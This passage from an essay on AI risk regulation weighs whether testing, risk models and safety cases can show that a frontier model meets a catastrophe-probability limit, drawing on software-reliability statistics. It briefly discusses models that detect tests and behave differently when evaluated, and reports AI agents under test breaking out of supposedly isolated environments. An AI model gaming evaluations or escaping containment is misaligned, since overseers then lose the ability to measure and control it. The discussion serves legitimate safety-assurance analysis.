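Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute reject this approach. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that society already has risk thresholds for dangerous systems, which grew out of Cold War work on nuclear safety. They say AI companies and safety organisations have replaced these with vaguer and weaker ones, and justified the change by citing an arms race and speculative fears of extinction. They call this "safety revisionism". They are especially concerned about military uses, where a badly tested model could kill people, and about the lack of any democratic decision on how much harm is acceptable.

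This criticism is strongest when someone puts a general-purpose model into a system that already has a safety standard. Aviation rules require safety-critical code to be traceable to written requirements, and nobody can do that for the billions of numbers in a language model. A developer might show that its model falls below every threshold in its own policy, but that would be no evidence that the model could safely fly a plane. Khlaaf and West are right that such a model should have to meet the aviation standard before anyone uses it in a cockpit.

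*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it. Usually, an organisation defines what a system is for and how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the danger. It might decide, for example, that no single failure may cause a loss of life. AI developers often begin instead by testing what the model can do, and most don't systematically list the ways people might misuse it.

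But the older standards don't cover everything a chatbot can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing standards for managing AI risk mostly address narrow-purpose systems. Engineers who analyse a reactor also assume that they can identify most of the ways it might fail, which Jackson and colleagues consider a poor assumption for AI that works in open-ended settings. And a criminal who asks a chatbot to help him attack a hospital's computers isn't using it as part of any certified system, so in that case the company's threshold didn't replace a stricter standard.

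## Can a developer show that an AI system meets a risk threshold?

If a government set a maximum probability of catastrophe, developers would need evidence that their systems stay below it. Tests can show that a system rarely makes ordinary mistakes, but the limits proposed for catastrophes are so low that no feasible amount of testing could show that a system meets them. Developers would also have to rely on an argument that the system meets the limit, which might be wrong.

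### How much a clean record shows

The factory that tested 3,000 gas valves without a failure could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail. The same calculation works for any number of tests. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence rejects every value of p that would have given this clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value left is the one for which:

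(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to hourly failure rates, including aviation's one in a billion.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
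| 1 in a million per hour | 3 million | 340 years | 12 days |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixes the fault, the earlier trials were of a different system, so strictly speaking the count of trials starts again from zero.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and worked out how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure. The wait was about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

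Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. When Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs, they found that discovering the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures and take ever longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

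Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program. After watching it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, she should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, she would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure. Anyone who feels that confident after a short test must have got most of that confidence elsewhere, perhaps from trusting the designers.

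A developer's record with earlier products is weak evidence for the same reason. If n earlier products all met the requirement, and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one does is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 22. This estimate also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, but AI companies release new models mainly because the new models can do things the old ones couldn't.

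AI developers have one advantage over aircraft manufacturers because they can copy their product cheaply. A million copies could run for a total of three billion hours in about four months. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short article that revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that cheap computing only shifts the doubt to the simulated environment and to whatever decides whether each result is a failure. No person could read three billion hours of an AI's work, so another program would have to check it, and that program might miss any kind of harm its designers hadn't thought of.

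Running extra copies doesn't help to test a limit on the risk to humanity, because each trial is a year in which the whole world uses the system, and such trials can't run in parallel. Confirming Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year would therefore take 300 million years. Counting the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release as four trials without a catastrophe shows with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk was below about 53%. Nobody thinks the risk was near that high, but the reasons for thinking it was lower don't come from the number of years without a catastrophe.

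### When tests don't resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the situations the system will meet in use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in reply to only one in a billion ordinary prompts. Someone who wants those instructions will search for a prompt that works, use it every time, and perhaps post it online. A regulator could learn almost nothing about the risk from such a person from the developer's one-in-a-billion figure, even though the figure is correct for ordinary prompts.

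Conditions also change after testing, as developers update their models and users connect them to new tools. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers could not use a program's test results from one environment to predict its reliability in another. They added that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Retraining a model to remove one unwanted behavior carries a similar risk.

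It is harder to show that a system meets a risk threshold if the system can recognise a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have revealed this, however many times it was run. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model could learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that red teams increasingly struggle against models that can detect a test and adapt to it.

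Tests of dangerous abilities can also underestimate what a model can do. If testers fail to get a model to design a virus, the model may be unable to do it, or they may have asked in the wrong way. A test can therefore establish the least that a model can do but not the most, which makes it much easier to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold than that it hasn't.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

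Since nobody can test for a very rare catastrophe directly, the developer has to argue that it is rare. As with the particle colliders, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the argument is wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues write the full probability as a sum:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the developer's figure. If the developer refined the argument until it gave one in a trillion, but those two chances stayed the same, the total risk would still be about one in 100,000.

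A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. These figures don't measure how often arguments about AI safety are wrong, but they make it hard to believe that only one in a million is.

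In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations, although their developers had believed the tests were isolated. We can't calculate a failure rate from this without knowing how many similar tests stayed isolated. But a developer whose safety argument relies on isolation can no longer treat the chance of being wrong about it as negligible.

If a risk estimate of 30% is mistaken, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and the true risk could be much higher.

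Developers can reduce the second term in two ways. One is to add an independent argument. If two arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still 1%, the total risk falls to about one in 90 million. But arguments about the same AI system usually share assumptions. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a low score for deception and a clean red-team report could both be misleading for the same reason.

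The other way is to make a mistake in the safety argument less dangerous. If the system is so weak that the chance of catastrophe would be only one in a million even if the argument were wrong, the total risk in the first example falls to two in a billion. This is one reason to limit what a system can do instead of relying on an argument that it won't do anything bad.

### Tracing the paths to harm

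Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have adapted the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment to AI. The method usually relies on dividing a system into parts with known failure rates, such as a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers, and on anticipating how the system can fail. The researchers warn that nobody can divide a neural network this way, and that an AI system may develop ways to fail that its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

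Their assessors work through a list of the system's abilities, its areas of expertise, its access to the world and the parts of society it could damage. For each item, they ask what could go wrong if the system were as strong in that respect as it plausibly could be. They consider harm from competence, such as planning an effective cyberattack, as well as harm from incompetence, such as misunderstanding an instruction. They then describe a path from the system to the harm and estimate the probability of each step. With invented numbers, a path might look like this:

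| Step | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| The model can find serious flaws in the software that runs a power grid | 1 in 2 |
| A criminal gets past the safeguards and uses it for this | 1 in 50 |
| The attack causes a long blackout that kills people | 1 in 100 |

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000 over whatever period the assessors have chosen. They report the likelihood as one of nine bands, from more than 1 in 10 down to less than one in a trillion, and place the severity on a six-point scale that ends in global catastrophe. A table converts the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members disagree, they compare their reasons and may revise their estimates, and the final report uses the highest estimate that remains.

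Broad bands avoid overstating the precision of rough guesses, but the guesses are still the weakest part of the method. If an assessor were wrong by a factor of three on each of five steps, all in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of about 240. Written reasons let a reviewer challenge a step, but unless someone can measure that step, the reviewer can only reply with another guess.

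The summary also doesn't show how small risks add up. It reports only the highest risk level among all the paths, so a system with one path at 1 in a million gets the same level as a system with a hundred such paths, whose total risk is about 1 in 10,000. The method also produces a table that counts the paths at each level, and a regulator applying a threshold would need to start there. The table includes only paths that somebody thought of, so Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". When they published the paper, their tool was an early version of a spreadsheet in its first user tests, so it had no record of predictions to check.

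Steps in a path may also depend on one another. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect this dependence. Suppose that planning a biological attack, making the pathogen and releasing it each succeed in one attempt in ten. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. But if one group in ten is skilled enough to do all three steps and the others can do none of them, the whole attack succeeds once in ten attempts. Each step has the same success rate in both cases, so an analyst who studied the steps separately could misjudge the attack's chance of success by a factor of 100.

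Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, want developers to build risk models that combine a full account of how harm could happen with estimates of how likely and how severe it would be. Independent experts would audit these risk models, and regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance. A score on a test of an AI system's dangerous abilities is only an input to such a risk model.

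The weakest part of these models is the link between the score and the real world. In the power-grid example, an analyst has to convert "solved 70% of the hacking exercises" into a probability that a criminal could cause a blackout. Experts can estimate this probability, but no one has seen enough AI-assisted attacks on power grids to know whether their estimates are accurate. Touzet and colleagues list finding a validated way to make this conversion as an open problem.

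A survey of nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. Aviation, for example, bans designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, and an engineer can check for this by examining the design. Developers can check little of an AI model this way, because training produces its inner workings without anyone specifying them. A limit on AI risk would therefore have to rely more on estimates than the limits for aircraft and reactors do.

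### Safety cases

Whoever writes a safety case has to explain why such evidence is sufficient, not just list completed tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them.

They sketch a case for an imaginary chatbot with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use. It has an explicit limit, under which the yearly chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people must be below one in 10 million. The argument runs roughly as follows:

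1. The developer identifies the ways in which the chatbot could cause a disaster.
2. Experts decide which abilities it would need, and turn these into red lines.
3. Tests and outside red teams find that the chatbot is short of every red line, with a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people use it.
4. The chatbot therefore can't cause such a disaster even if it tries, so the risk is below the limit.

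The last step doesn't follow from the others, because neither the tests nor the experts' discussion produces a figure of one in 10 million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the experts missed a dangerous ability or drew a red line in the wrong place, and that if they did, the chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing such a disaster. The risk is then one in a million a year, ten times the limit, however well the chatbot did in the tests. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that a case of this form would be sound. But this form fits current company policies best, since they already depend on capability thresholds.

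If a model does have dangerous abilities, its developer would have to argue that the safeguards work or that the model won't use those abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

Safety cases also have critics in the industries that invented them. Some argue that they create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners think they work. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a writer may define the system's use too narrowly to keep the argument manageable, and so leave out dangerous uses. They also say that one false claim can invalidate the whole argument.

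Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Most AI safety cases concern the decision to release a finished model. Engineers who argue that an aircraft engine is safe cite the choices they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, as well as its test results, and they keep revising the case until the engine goes out of service. An AI developer who worked this way would begin before training, for instance by asking whether to leave dangerous biology out of the training data.

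Feakins and colleagues also found an AI safety case that cited test results as direct support for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. They worry that such documents could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a related concern that asking developers to argue for safety harms their reasoning, and he thinks they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That may be true of the best ones, but a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release will be tempted to write one that merely justifies its plans. An independent reviewer who can refuse permission for the release would probably do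 more to prevent this than better instructions for the writer.

### Is a doubtful number better than none?

Some people think it is better not to ask for an estimate of one in 10 million if nobody can verify it. Littlewood and Strigini describe respected engineers who consider it infeasible to put a probability on design faults, and who think that demanding one wastes resources and tempts people into self-delusion. Other engineers agree that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, and conclude that aviation was right to certify software by checking its development process.

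Both sides can find some support in the history of the space shuttle. After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The managers' figure was badly misleading, since NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. But because they had given a number instead of just calling the shuttle "very safe", Feynman could show that their estimate was absurd. He pointed out that it implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

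Dropping the number also leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The usual alternative is a list of good practices, and nobody knows how much safety they provide. One example is IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the engineers who rely on it still couldn't agree on what following its practices proved about a finished system. To decide whether one set of practices is better than another, someone has to estimate how often the resulting systems fail.

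Littlewood and Strigini argue that a probability should come with a statement of how confident people are in it. An analyst might be 90% sure that a flight control system fails less than once in 100,000 hours, but only 30% sure that it fails less than once in a billion hours. A manufacturer may find the second figure embarrassing, but Littlewood and Strigini say it is "a benefit, not a defect" that the method can expose how little anyone knows before a system enters service.

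This seems right, provided that developers report their confidence along with the number. The summary of the Reactor Safety Study left out most of the uncertainty, and a press release that gave an AI model's risk of catastrophe as "1 in 4.2 million" would make the same mistake. No current method could distinguish that figure from 1 in 40,000, so its precision would mislead people.

The value of a required estimate also depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose that competent analysts' estimates of an AI system's risk range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, and the limit is 1 in a million. If a regulator has to show that the system is too dangerous, the developer can point to the lower estimates and continue. If the developer has to show that the system is safe enough, it has to rule out the higher estimates with evidence or make the system less dangerous. Doubts about the numbers are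 then a reason to withhold permission, so a developer who dismissed every estimate as guesswork would be admitting that it couldn't show that the system meets the limit.

A regulator may then be tempted to accept a weak argument because the alternative is to refuse everyone. Littlewood and Strigini saw something like this with nuclear reactors. The British requirement for a reactor's protection system went from one failure in 10 million demands at Sizewell B to one in a billion for a later design, but people's ability to check it did not improve to match. Littlewood and Strigini would prefer regulators to say openly that they are accepting more risk, at least at the start of a system's life, and to treat this as a political decision about what is acceptable. A developer might be able to show that it meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 on a serious but survivable failure, and regulators could tighten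 that limit as experience accumulated, which they couldn't do with a limit on extinction.
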